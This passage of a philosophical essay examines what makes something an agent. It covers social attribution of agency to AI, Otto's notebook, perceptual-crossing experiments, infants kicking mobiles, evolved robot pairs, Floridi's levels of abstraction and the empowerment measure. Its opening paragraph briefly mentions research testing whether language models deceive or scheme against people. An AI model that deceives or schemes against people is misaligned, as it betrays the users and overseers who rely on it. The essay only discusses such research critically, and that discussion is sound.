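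Timaite and Castelle run into this difficulty. They discuss researchers who test whether language models deceive people or scheme against them, and argue that these researchers build into their experiments the assumption that they will find what they are looking for. They say that, on their theory, language models are agents, but only for these researchers. Yet they compare the researchers to Azande witch-doctors, who used divination to discover the hidden agent behind a misfortune. The comparison is a criticism only if the researchers, like the witch-doctors, have got something wrong.

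One reply is that a single person's attribution isn't enough. Banknotes are money only because people accept them, but a shopkeeper who accepts a forged note is still mistaken, because the note doesn't meet the conditions everyone else relies on. An ELIZA user could be mistaken in the same way. Timaite and Castelle seem to mean something like this when they say that AI agency will become coherent only when people *consistently* hold such systems accountable, or the law does. This reply accounts for individual errors, but not for the rain god, whom a whole society may have accepted.

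The licence may also have conditions that its holder must keep meeting. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for autonomous vehicles to drive. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame the agent for a failure, whether it can answer for what it did, and whether they would give it a present and expect one back. In 2025 they thought these questions sounded absurd, partly because the models of the time did not keep learning from how people treated them, and partly because it was doubtful how well the models' later explanations related to their earlier outputs. The rain god would also do badly on the question of answering for what he did, because he never explains his actions.

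This reply is more convincing, but it makes the licence depend on abilities as well as on recognition. Whether a model's explanation matches what produced its answer is a fact about the model that no society can grant. A defender of an internal account will then ask why the abilities alone are not enough.

Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Creativity*, explicitly distinguish a system's "autonomy", its capacity to work without human intervention, from its "agency", the degree to which people perceive it as an influential participant in creative work. A songwriter who thinks a program composes independently, when it does little without her, is wrong about its autonomy, but she can hardly be wrong about its agency, because that consists in how people perceive it. The distinction is useful for studying creative work, but it only reclassifies such errors as errors about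 autonomy rather than agency.

Wrongly refusing the licence is a harder case for the status claim than wrongly granting it. Slave states in the American South denied enslaved people the capacity to make contracts but prosecuted them for crimes. Enslaved people planned, bargained and escaped regardless of their legal status. Someone who accepts the status claim can say that they should have had the status they lacked, but there has to be a reason why, and the obvious one is that they were already agents.

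Sharon Krause's *Agency* takes a middle position that fits this case better. She thinks agency involves both taking an initiative and having an effect on the world, which depends partly on how other people respond. Suppose a woman makes a proposal at a meeting and nobody reacts. Ten minutes later a colleague makes the same proposal and everyone adopts it. She took an initiative, but the others' response decided whether it changed anything. For Krause, such responses are part of what makes up agency, but agency does not exist *only* in social practices. A society can therefore limit people's agency by ignoring or blocking what they do, without abolishing it. ELIZA's users could also be mistaken, if there was no initiative for them to respond to. What counts as an initiative remains open, and the intentional and enactive accounts give rival answers.

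Timaite and Castelle argue that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because the blame for failures may then fall on an opaque neural network instead of the people who built it. They call the legal version of this "agency washing". Monica Casper made a similar criticism of actor-network theory in 1994, warning that attributing agency to things could deflect attention from human power and accountability. Timaite and Castelle's charge assumes that blaming the model would be a mistake. But it need not rest on a theory of agency, since there are practical reasons to hold the developers responsible. Unlike the model, they can pay damages and withdraw the product.

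The incentive is plausible, but Timaite and Castelle offer little evidence that talk of increasing agency has shifted blame in practice. Chan and colleagues state that recognising agency in algorithmic systems does not absolve humans of responsibility. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite experimental research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. Schreiber argues that attributing agency to machines need not take anything away from people. He is right about causes, since a crash may require both a careless driver and faulty software. His argument is weaker for compensation, because when a court assigns part of the damages to one party, the others usually have less to pay.

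Striano objects that holding programmers responsible for everything a trained system does would be like holding his parents and teachers responsible for his article. The comparison works best for behaviour nobody could have foreseen. It is weaker when a company keeps selling the system and can change it after the first complaint.

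## Whether interaction makes up agency or only brings it about

The interactive view holds that interaction helps to produce agents and is also part of what acting is, while the action is going on. Its opponents readily accept the first claim, so the view depends on the second. Showing that interaction is one of the causes of agency is therefore not enough to establish the view, although a causal link can be enough for legal liability, as when a company owes damages for a crash simply because its software was one of the causes.

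The causal and constitutive views can disagree about even a simple action, such as a potter pressing her thumb into a turning pot to make a groove. On the causal view, whatever makes her an agent at that moment is in her, and the clay is only a source of information and the material she shapes. On the constitutive view, her agency includes the exchange between thumb and clay, so a description of the potter alone would leave out part of her agency.

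The constitutive claim is false if the potter would still be an agent once all interaction stopped. It could still be false even if she would stop being one. A reading lamp goes out when it is unplugged, for example, but the power station is not part of the lamp. Defenders of the claim therefore have to show both that agency depends on present interaction and that this interaction is part of agency rather than only something that sustains it.

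### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that part of a mind can lie outside the body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the museum's address in the notebook, and goes there too.

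Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They require that Otto reliably have the notebook with him, find things in it easily and trust what he finds without checking it, which rules out a directory in a library he rarely visits.

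The argument is about belief, but it matters for agency because, on the intentional account, people act on their beliefs. If one of Otto's beliefs is in his notebook, then part of what makes his walk to the museum an action is outside his body.

In *The Bounds of Cognition* and other works, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that arguments like this often conclude that something is part of a mind because it interacts with the mind. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. The kidneys filter blood, for example, and the heart affects how they do it by pumping blood through them, but the heart does no filtering. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature of the room changes, and its bending affects the room in turn, but this is no reason to think that the bending extends into the room.

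Adams and Aizawa also argue that the marks in the notebook are about 53rd Street only because people use such marks that way, whereas Inga's memory needs no convention to be about the street. This is close to Searle's distinction between thoughts and written words. They add that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as a tendency to recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

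Clark replied that the argument never rested on coupling alone. In his view, the notebook is part of Otto's mind because of the job it does, and carrying it everywhere only makes it available for that job. This seems to answer the charge of a fallacy, although it leaves open whether doing the job is enough. But the reply is of little use to the interactive view, because Otto's notebook never responds to him, and the two together would just be a slightly larger system, as self-contained as Inga.

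Enactivists have a different reply. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2009 that sense-making, an agent's activity of giving meaning to its surroundings, is a relation and therefore has no location. In a similar way, both hands are part of a handshake, and neither is an outside influence on it. If agency is like a handshake, it cannot spread from the head into the world, because it was never only in the head. Adams and Aizawa could accept this about handshakes and still ask why agency should resemble a handshake more than it resembles the filtering of blood.

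Hanne De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Shaun Gallagher tried to make the distinction easier to apply in *Can Social Interaction Constitute Social Cognition?* (2010). They call something a contextual factor if changing it changes the phenomenon, an enabling condition if the phenomenon cannot occur without it, and a constitutive element if it is part of the processes that produce the phenomenon. *The interactive brain hypothesis* (2012) makes a fairly modest claim by these definitions, since its abstract gives interaction only an "enabling" role.

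The definition of a constitutive element is awkward because it seems to include the heat of an oven, which is surely part of the process that produces a loaf but was meant to be a plain example of a cause. De Jaegher and her colleagues could answer that a loaf is the product of baking, whereas understanding another person is itself a process, so its parts are processes too. Even then, they need evidence that a particular interaction is part of that process and not just an influence on it. Much of the debate has been about one experiment, in which pairs of people could barely sense each other.

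### Two people on a line

The experiment grew out of work on how a single person perceives space. In an earlier study by Charles Lenay and colleagues, a blindfolded person explored her surroundings with one light-sensitive cell, which switched a stimulator on her skin on or off. Lenay and Stewart (2012) report in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* that people could still locate a light. A signal that is either on or off contains no information about space, so Lenay and Stewart conclude that the perception depends on the person's exploratory movements.

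Their opponents can agree with them about the movements. Lenay and Steiner (2010, *Beyond the internalist externalist debate*) describe a rival view on which the experience of an outside space ultimately depends on representations in the head, which the brain updates whenever the eyes or hands move. On this view, moving the cell is a cause of the perception because it gives the brain what it needs to build the representation.

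Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, took the same approach to perceiving another person. Ten pairs took part, with the members of each pair blindfolded in separate rooms. Each participant used a mouse to move along a 600-pixel virtual line whose ends joined to form a circle. Whenever she met something on the line, she felt a touch on a finger of her free hand.

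Each player could meet three things, which were the same width and felt the same: her partner, a fixed object, and a lure that copied her partner's movements from exactly 50 pixels to one side. Both players felt it when they met each other, but when a player met the lure, only she felt anything. The players had to click whenever they thought they had found their partner.

Lenay and Stewart give the overall results as follows.

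| What the player had met | Share of clicks | Share of touches | Clicks relative to touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 66% | 52% | 1.26 |
| Lure | 23% | 15% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 11% | 33% | 0.33 |

Players clicked on their partners more often than on the lure, but they also touched their partners much more often. Per touch, they clicked on the lure at least as readily as on the partner. They could tell moving things from the fixed object, but there is no sign that they could tell a person from a copy of her movements.

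Lenay and Stewart explain the success by a habit that nearly everyone develops in such tasks. A player who feels something turns back to find it again. If she felt her partner, the partner has felt the touch too and also turns back, so the two tend to keep meeting. If she felt the lure, the partner has felt nothing and carries on, taking the lure with her, so the contact soon breaks off. Most clicks were correct mainly because this habit kept bringing the players back to each other.

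In *Interaction and social cognition*, John Michael and Søren Overgaard (2012) deny that this supports the constitutive claim. They think the interaction helped the players make their judgements by simplifying each player's task. A related objection is that clicking automatically at random moments would have been correct about as often. If so, the interaction explains why the clicks landed in the right place, but it was not part of recognising a partner, because little recognition took place.

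As a defender can point out, the *pair* succeeded even though neither player did so alone, and the interaction was plainly part of that success. But finding each other takes two people by definition, as meeting does, so the pair's success is poor evidence about whether recognising someone or acting takes two. The experiment therefore favours the causal reading of recognition. It has even less bearing on whether interaction makes up agency, since both players were agents before they began to interact.

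### What the players noticed

Later experiments tested for the individual recognition that was missing in 2009. Lenay and Stewart gave each object its own sound, using a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell. Twenty people explored the line in four two-minute sessions and then had to match each sound to an object. They identified their partner's sound correctly in 77.5% of all sessions and 85% of the final ones. Someone who identified only the fixed object and guessed between the other two would have been right half the time.

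Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, object that the sounds made recognition too easy, because a player could succeed by noticing which of the two moving sounds she heard more often. They removed the sounds and instead told 17 pairs that they were teams and should help each other. Each pair played 15 one-minute rounds, in which each player could click once. A correct click gained the team a point and a wrong one lost a point, but nobody learned the scores until the study ended.

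The median player was right 92% of the time. This time, contact with the partner also made a click more likely. Players clicked after 1.17% of contacts with the partner, compared with 0.65% of contacts with the lure and 0.20% of contacts with the fixed object. The percentages are low because players made so many contacts, almost 29,000 with partners alone.

Cooperation may explain the improvement, as Froese and colleagues argue, but their experiment also differed from the original in other ways. The lure was 150 units from the partner instead of 50, and players could click only once, which gave them a reason to wait until they were sure. The difference in clicking rates might also arise without special sensitivity to a partner's responses. Lenay and Stewart had found that people were more likely to click after a moving object touched them several times in quick succession, and contact with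 a partner is more likely to produce such a series.

The most interesting results are the players' ratings of how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence. They gave these ratings after clicking, on a scale from 1 for no experience to 4 for a clear one. The average was 3.11 when both players had clicked correctly in that round. When only one had, that player's average was 2.75, which was no higher than the 2.89 for wrong clicks.

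Turn-taking showed a similar pattern. In some rounds, one player moved back and forth over the other, who kept still, and then they swapped roles. On a scale from 0 to 1, turn-taking in the ten seconds before clicks averaged 0.23 in rounds where both players succeeded and 0.14 where only one did.

Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, repeated the experiment with ten pairs in Mexico City. Players reported a clear experience of their partner for 44% of correct clicks in jointly successful rounds, 20% of other correct clicks and 16% of wrong clicks. On average, the experience became clearer over about the first five rounds, but there was no convincing sign that players got better at clicking correctly.

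They conclude from this that only the performance of the pair can explain how clearly each player felt the other's presence. They distinguish a weak and a strong version of this idea. In the weak version, each player has her own experience, but the ongoing interaction is part of its basis. In the strong version, two people can share a single experience. They looked for evidence of the strong version by testing whether players felt each other more clearly when both clicked within three seconds of each other. They found no clear direct effect, and they describe the evidence for shared experience as indirect.

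The weak version has better support, but a critic could explain that support more simply. A long and regular exchange gives both players good evidence that someone is there, so both are likely to click correctly and feel sure. Joint success would then be a sign that each player had received good evidence. The statistical model in the replication included who clicked correctly, the delay between clicks and the round number, but not how the contact had gone, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

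One player in the 2014 experiment clicked 11 times, always correctly, and in nine of those rounds the partner was correct too. Yet each time the player reported no experience of the partner. This is hard for everyone to explain. Froese and colleagues suggest that awareness of others may also require emotional engagement, which they did not measure. If the reports are accurate, people can coordinate successfully without feeling that anyone is there, which is a further reason to distinguish being a source of action from having a point of view.

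Players' own descriptions suggest how much each of them contributed. Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *Dancing together in virtual space*, collected written reports from 54 people after the task. One had tried to catch the partner and then waited to be caught. Another compared the contact to a blind dance, with leading and being led at the same time. The second description fits the interactive view well, but the first describes someone trying out a plan on whatever they had come into contact with.

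*Using minimal human-computer interfaces for studying the interactive development of social awareness* compares the task to a small, sped-up model of development. On this interpretation, the experiments are about how awareness of others forms, and both sides can accept that interaction helps it form.

An experiment to separate the two readings would have to test whether recognition needs the interaction itself or only the information it provides. An experimenter could record all the touches and movements from a successful round, then play the touches to a new person while showing her the movements that produced them. If she could tell that the touches came from a live partner as reliably as the original player did, the interaction would seem to be a replaceable source of information. If people could tell only while taking part, recognition would depend on present interaction, as the constitutive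 claim requires. Critics could still say that people understand information better when their own movements produce it, but they would have to explain why.

### The baby and the mobile

The players on the line were adults who had been agents for decades. Researchers can study agency nearer its beginning in babies. In a procedure used since the 1960s, an experimenter ties a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that the mobile moves when the baby kicks. Most babies start to kick more. The usual explanation is that the moving mobile rewards the kicking.

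Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, used motion capture to examine this more closely in 16 babies aged three to four months. The babies first lay under a still mobile for about two minutes. The experimenter then moved the mobile, without matching its movements to the baby's. Next, for up to six minutes, ribbons connected one foot to a sensor that turned the mobile, and bigger kicks turned it faster. Finally, the experimenter detached the ribbons and the mobile stayed still again.

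When the experimenter moved the mobile, the babies moved their feet 34% less than before, which is surprising if the mobile's movement rewards kicking. With the ribbons attached, their average foot movement rose from 6.42 metres in the first minute to 10.12 metres in their most active minute. After the experimenter removed the ribbons, the babies kept kicking although their kicks no longer moved the mobile, and the average was 10.30 metres.

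The correlation between the movements of the connected foot and the mobile also rose to 0.73 in the third phase, from 0.24 when the experimenter controlled the mobile, but this is partly because the apparatus made the mobile follow that foot. Changes within the baby are more informative. In one baby whom Sloan and colleagues studied in detail, the two feet became less coordinated with each other while the connected foot and the mobile were moving closely together.

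They are mainly interested in timing. The babies tended to move for about three seconds and then pause for about two, and Sloan and colleagues think both the movement and the pauses were useful. If a baby kicked without a break, the mobile would keep turning, and the baby couldn't tell whether something else was turning it. When the baby stops, it finds out that the mobile stops too. The pauses therefore work like the control condition in an experiment, whether or not the baby intends them to.

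Some babies suddenly began kicking more. The baby studied in detail nearly doubled his rate of movement after about 95 seconds, while another was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. Sloan and colleagues interpret the sudden change as the moment the baby discovers that he can make things happen. They compare it to a phase transition, an abrupt change in how a whole system behaves, such as water freezing. The system here includes both the baby and the mobile. *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology* quotes a related claim by Sloan's co-author Scott Kelso, that the sense of self emerges as a "collective effect". In his model, equations describe how the baby's movements and the mobile's affect each other.

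The evidence for a phase transition is mixed. Physical systems usually fluctuate more just before such a change. Some babies showed this, but in the baby studied in detail the fluctuations shrank. Sloan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that he was exploring less and becoming more certain. If both larger and smaller fluctuations can count as signs of a transition, it is hard to see what would count against one. Sloan and colleagues also describe the discovery as conscious, but a burst of kicking cannot show what the baby felt.

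The last phase comes close to stopping the interaction while leaving the past unchanged. After the loop between foot and mobile was broken, the babies kept kicking at about the same rate, which Sloan and colleagues interpret as expecting the mobile to respond and trying to restore the connection. On this interpretation, something that the interaction had produced in the baby persisted without it. This favours the causal reading, because if the baby's new agency had consisted in the loop, it should have ended when the loop did.

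An enactivist could reply that the baby was no longer making the mobile move, only trying to, and that trying without any result soon stops. She could add that the baby was still interacting with the crib, the air and his own body. The first reply is right about moving the mobile, but trying is already something an agent does. The second makes the constitutive claim easier to defend but harder to test, because a living baby is always interacting with something.

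The babies may also have simply been excited or annoyed when the mobile stopped, in which case their kicking shows no expectation. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, say that it remains unclear how babies organise their movements into actions. A follow-up could test whether a baby who has learned to move one mobile learns faster with a different toy, perhaps one that responds to arm movements. If so, the baby would seem to have learned something general that it can use in new situations. If it had to start over with every new toy, what it had learned would look much more like a feature of its relationship with one toy.

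### Pairs that exist only in a computer

In a simulation, researchers can remove an interaction completely and examine everything that happens inside an agent. Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, simulated pairs of small round robots in an empty space. Each robot emitted a sound that faded with distance and heard the other through two sensors. Only two connected artificial neurons, placed between the sensors and the motors, controlled its movements and sound.

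Candadai and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to select robots for the complexity of their neural activity over 500 generations, and repeated the process 100 times. They measured complexity by entropy, which is higher when activity is more varied and harder to predict. Although the selection did not reward interaction, the robots evolved to move towards and away from each other in coordinated patterns. Their neural activity was more complex than that of robots selected for complexity in isolation. When Candadai and colleagues disabled the interacting robots' sensors, those robots' neural activity became less complex than that of the robots evolved in isolation.

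A solitary robot cannot catch up, for a mathematical reason. The state of two neurons is a point on a plane, and it traces a path as it changes. If nothing from outside affects the neurons, each point determines where the path goes next. The path can never cross itself, because it would have to continue in two directions from the crossing. In the long run it can only come to rest or go round a loop. With a third changing quantity, the path can pass over itself and need never repeat, and in an interacting pair the partner supplies the extra quantities.

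*Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that, in simulations, two-neuron robots interacting with a partner had higher-dimensional neural activity than three-neuron robots on their own.

This shows that two neurons can do things with outside input that they could never do alone. But the input need not come from an interaction. A recorded sound that changes over time would also supply a third quantity, although it would not respond to anything. Candadai and colleagues therefore replaced one robot in each pair with a "ghost" that replayed its earlier movements. The complexity of the other robot's activity usually fell. In one pair, the robots had complexity scores of 0.76 and 0.88 together, and the live robot scored 0.47 with a ghost.

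The ghost is a good control and supports the claim that responsiveness matters, but it does not show that every unresponsive signal would do worse. The robots had evolved with live partners, so a fairer comparison would use the most stimulating recording anyone could find and robots that had evolved with recordings. If live partners still did better, responsiveness would have some advantage that a rich signal could not replace.

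Complexity is also not the same as agency. A robot with random neural activity would have very high entropy but would hardly be a better agent. Candadai and colleagues chose entropy partly because other research has linked it to better performance and higher levels of consciousness, but those links do not make it a measure of either. On the enactive account, these robots are not agents anyway, because they do nothing to keep themselves in existence.

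They conclude that a robot's behaviour during interaction arises from the whole system of both robots and their environment. If so, activity in one robot's neurons shows only part of that system. Someone who rejects this conclusion can still accept every result and describe the other robot as an unusually good source of input.

A variation on the ghost shows why more data may not settle which of these descriptions is right. In a simulation without random noise, suppose the replay starts from exactly the same state as the original meeting and reproduces every sound. The live robot then hears the same sounds as before, so its neural activity is also the same. Something must have differed in the actual ghost tests, perhaps the starting positions, and the ghost could not adjust to the difference as a live partner would have. So interaction is very useful for keeping complex activity going, but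 the same activity could in principle occur without it.

The same would be true of a player on the line if, without her knowledge, her partner were replaced by a recording that happened to match her every move. She would feel the same touches, click at the same moment and report the same clear presence. If her experience were different because nobody was there, no click or rating could reveal it. A supporter of the constitutive claim can say that she has not recognised anyone, since there was no one to recognise. That is correct, but only in the way that a burn from a lamp is not sunburn, even if the two burns are exactly alike, because the word "sunburn" requires the sun to be the cause, which does not make the sun part of the burn.

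## Whether agency depends on where the observer draws the boundary

An interaction has at least two sides, so anyone who locates agency in interaction has to say which side is the agent. Suppose a potter presses a groove into clay with her thumb, and her agency includes the exchange between thumb and clay. Few people would say that the clay is making the groove in itself, but the agent might be the potter, the potter and her wheel, or the whole workshop. Nothing about the exchange determines which.

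The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn to act from rewards. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a rule that takes the history of an exchange and gives the next action, and an environment as a rule that takes the history and gives the next observation. They point out that the two labels can be swapped, as they can in the equations that Barandiaran and colleagues started from. So either an observer chooses which side to call the agent, or some further fact about that side makes it the agent.

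Engineers who build AI systems from several parts face the boundary question in practice. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) say that a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They rated language models low on the second condition because they thought the models captured only correlations between prompts and responses. Yet they argue that several such models, interacting with tools and people, could reason about causes in ways that no single model could. How much agency there is then depends on whether one draws the boundary around a model or around the whole collection. It is also unclear where the collection ends, because Miehling and colleagues count everything external to the system as its environment but also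 say that the system's agency can emerge from interactions with that environment.

### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders hold that something is an agent only at a given level of abstraction, which makes the observer's choice of level part of the definition of an agent. A companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated set of possible values and a statement of what it represents. For a driver, a traffic light has one observable, its colour, which can be red, amber or green. Someone building the light needs a different level, with wavelengths instead of colour names.

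An orderly system can look random when the observer's level of abstraction leaves out some details. Floridi and Sanders imagine a chess spectator who sees only which column each piece is in, with the columns running from one player to the other. To her, a rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen by chance. A second spectator who sees only the rows is equally confused, but the two could reconstruct the game by combining their records.

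At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. An observer applies these criteria using only the observables at that level. To someone who watches a rock for ten seconds from ten metres away, the rock is not interactive, but over a longer period it responds to its surroundings by eroding, absorbing heat by day and giving it off at night.

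### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi's best example, in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, is a machine Donald Michie described in 1961. It plays noughts and crosses and consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it may have to move from. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If the machine loses, he removes a bead of the chosen colour from each box he used. He adds one bead of that colour after a draw and three after a win. After enough games, the machine stops losing.

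Floridi considers the machine at three levels.

| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moves of one game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with the beads and the instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone who sees one game cannot tell whether the machine's way of choosing moves ever changes, while someone who follows a long series can see from the results that it does. But an observer who looks into the boxes and reads the instructions finds that the operator has followed the same rule throughout, drawing from the matching box and then adjusting the beads according to the result. Only the number of beads has changed, and Floridi counts that as a change in the machine's state, not in its rules.

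Floridi extends this to software that learns. A program may be an agent at the level of a customer who can only use it but not at the level of a programmer who can read its code. He can say that a company would not stop its program from being an agent by publishing the code, because the program was always an agent at the customer's level and not at the programmer's.

The verdict at the most detailed level is doubtful, however. Floridi notes elsewhere in the chapter that a system may count as adaptable if its rules are stored in its state and the observer can see them there. The beads seem to fit this description, because they determine how likely each move is. His reasoning for the verdict would also apply to people. If brain chemistry follows fixed laws, an observer who recorded every molecule would see only changes of state and have to conclude that nobody ever adapts. It would be more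 reasonable to say that the third observer has found out *how* the machine adapts. On that view, she and the second observer agree that it is an agent, and the first has not watched for long enough.

The criteria may also be too easy to meet. According to Floridi and Sanders, a swinging pendulum appears autonomous at a level that leaves out gravity and air resistance. They say it becomes adaptive once the observer includes air resistance, and interactive once she includes the whistling sound it makes. A whistling pendulum would then seem to meet all three criteria. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that the criteria do not mention goals, and add a fourth condition that goals or objectives guide the system's behaviour. This would presumably exclude the pendulum, though someone then has to decide what counts as a goal.

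Floridi and Sanders hold that some levels of abstraction are better than others, depending on how well they fit together, how fully they use the same data, and how well they explain and predict. Stating one's level is therefore not enough to justify it, though these standards can leave several levels in use. Floridi and Sanders had used certain levels to argue that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents. People who agree on a level can still disagree about which of the differences visible at that level matter.

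### Four properties and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, who pointed out the symmetry between agents and environments, make a more general claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. They divide the conditions for agency proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues into four properties and argue that each requires its own prior commitment. A reference frame is the set of these commitments.

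Individuality requires a boundary. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Someone feeling her way across a dark room uses the stick much as she uses her hand, so it seems natural to count it as part of her. If she puts the stick on a table to measure it, it is another object in the room. The same question arises when a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes. A programmer can count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers, and this choice can change which way of acting is best for the agent.

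Deciding whether an entity is the source of its actions requires a choice of causal variables. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the movement comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's wingbeat seems to come from the bird. Abel and colleagues rely here on a method for finding agents in causal models. Its inventors say that its results depend on which variables the model contains. For example, a model of a glove puppet might have variables for the puppet's head and arms but none for the hand inside, and the puppet's movements would then seem to start in the puppet. In a model that includes the hand, they would not. This second model is better, because only it predicts what happens when the puppeteer takes her hand out.

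Having a goal requires a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without one, a rock can be described as trying to roll downhill, or even as trying to convince everyone who sees it that it is a rock. This is a familiar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the rewards a system is pursuing from its behaviour. A reward of zero for every action always fits, because it makes every possible behaviour equally good. Researchers exclude such answers with further principles, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Another option is Dennett's test of whether describing the system in terms of goals is useful.

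This is probably the strongest part of the argument, but it is about what an observer can infer from behaviour alone. Abel and colleagues themselves mention that interventions can help. A rock stops if someone blocks its path, but an ant heading for sugar will usually walk round an obstacle. On the enactive account, a bacterium's need for sugar comes from its metabolism, and it would have that need even if its behaviour left an observer in doubt.

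Judging whether a system is adaptive requires deciding which changes in its behaviour count. A vending machine gives out crisps when a customer presses one button and chocolate when she presses another. The machine is adapting to its customers if any difference in output counts, but not if only a change in what each button does counts. The disagreement about the matchbox machine likewise depends on whether changing the number of beads changes its rule.

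Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the reference frame because every property that makes it up does. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and say they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof.

Their conclusion is stronger than the claims that support it. They say that *any* measurement of agency is relative to a frame, but they claim only that two plausible sets of variables lead to opposite results about the source of action in some cases, and their claim about adaptivity covers only "many" systems. Agency also requires all four properties at once, so a system that lacked one of them in every reasonable frame would not be an agent in any of those frames, however much the other three varied.

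An observer has to adopt some frame even when all reasonable frames agree, but that alone does not make agency relative to the observer. Measurements that nobody considers relative also require such a choice. Someone who weighs a stone has to decide whether to include the mud on it. The muddy stone weighs more than the clean one because they are different objects, not because weight depends on the observer.

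### Relative as velocity is relative

When physicists say that velocity is relative to a reference frame, they do not mean that it is a matter of opinion. If a train travels at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to her seat, she moves at 31 metres per second relative to the platform. Both of her speeds are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Calculations in either frame also predict the same events, such as whether she will bump into a trolley in the aisle.

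Observers sometimes disagree much more about which facts to call agency than about the facts themselves. For example, an observer who has seen the machine play a long series of games and one who has looked into its matchboxes use different words for it. But if both know enough, they will expect the same results, and the second can explain why the first sees the machine as adaptable. Floridi and Sanders similarly require that when an analysis combines several levels, the behaviour at each level must be consistent with the behaviour at the others.

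The comparison between agency and velocity fails in two ways. First, there is a general rule for converting velocities between frames, but not for converting judgments about agency. Second, the platform and the train are equally good frames for measuring velocity, but some frames for agency are plainly worse than others. For example, assuming that a rock wants to convince people it is a rock predicts nothing that its weight and shape don't already predict.

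Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of commitments arbitrary, yet they suggest that people might choose frames by their power to predict or explain. If that standard works, the choice is arbitrary only where two frames explain a system equally well but lead to different verdicts. The rock is not such a case, and neither is a person without a stick. The person with the stick may be one, because it seems to make little difference whether one says that she is feeling the wall with her stick or that she and the stick are feeling it together.

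### How much control a place allows

*Empowerment*, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, gives a more exact example of how a measurement can change while the system stays the same. It measures how much a system can influence what it will later observe. As Abel and colleagues present the definition, it is

empowerment = max I(A; O)

Here A is the sequence of actions, O is the observation that follows, and I(A; O) is their mutual information, the amount that learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions.

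Consider a robot on a grid that can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It always knows which cell it is in, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. If nothing happens by chance, each action leads to exactly one cell, and the robot's one-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different cells it can be in after one action.

| Where the robot is | Cells it can be in after one step | Empowerment in bits |
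|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 |
| Beside one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 |
| Corridor | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| Dead end | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 |
| Sealed cell | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 |

The robot has the same motors and program in every row. Its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to zero because of where the walls are, so nobody could work out the figure by examining the robot alone. This fits the interactive view well, but an opponent of that view can accept it too, because what someone can bring about obviously depends on where she is.

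The robot's empowerment also depends on where the observer draws the boundary between robot and environment. Suppose the robot is on open floor with a faulty gearbox that replaces half of all commands with one of the five movements, chosen at random. The random movement is sometimes the commanded one, so the robot moves as commanded 60% of the time. If the gearbox counts as part of the environment, the robot's actions are its commands, and its empowerment is only about 0.55 bits. If the gearbox counts as part of the robot, its actions are the movements themselves. Each movement leads to a different cell, so the empowerment is 2.32 bits again.

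The higher figure is odd, since nothing in the robot can reliably choose a movement. It arises because the maximum covers every possible way of choosing actions, including ways that this robot cannot carry out. Abel and colleagues quote Philippe Capdepuy's remark that empowerment is a potential quantity and that "the actual controller of the agent is not considered". A robot programmed always to stay put would also have 2.32 bits on open floor. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one. This is true even if the car stays parked.

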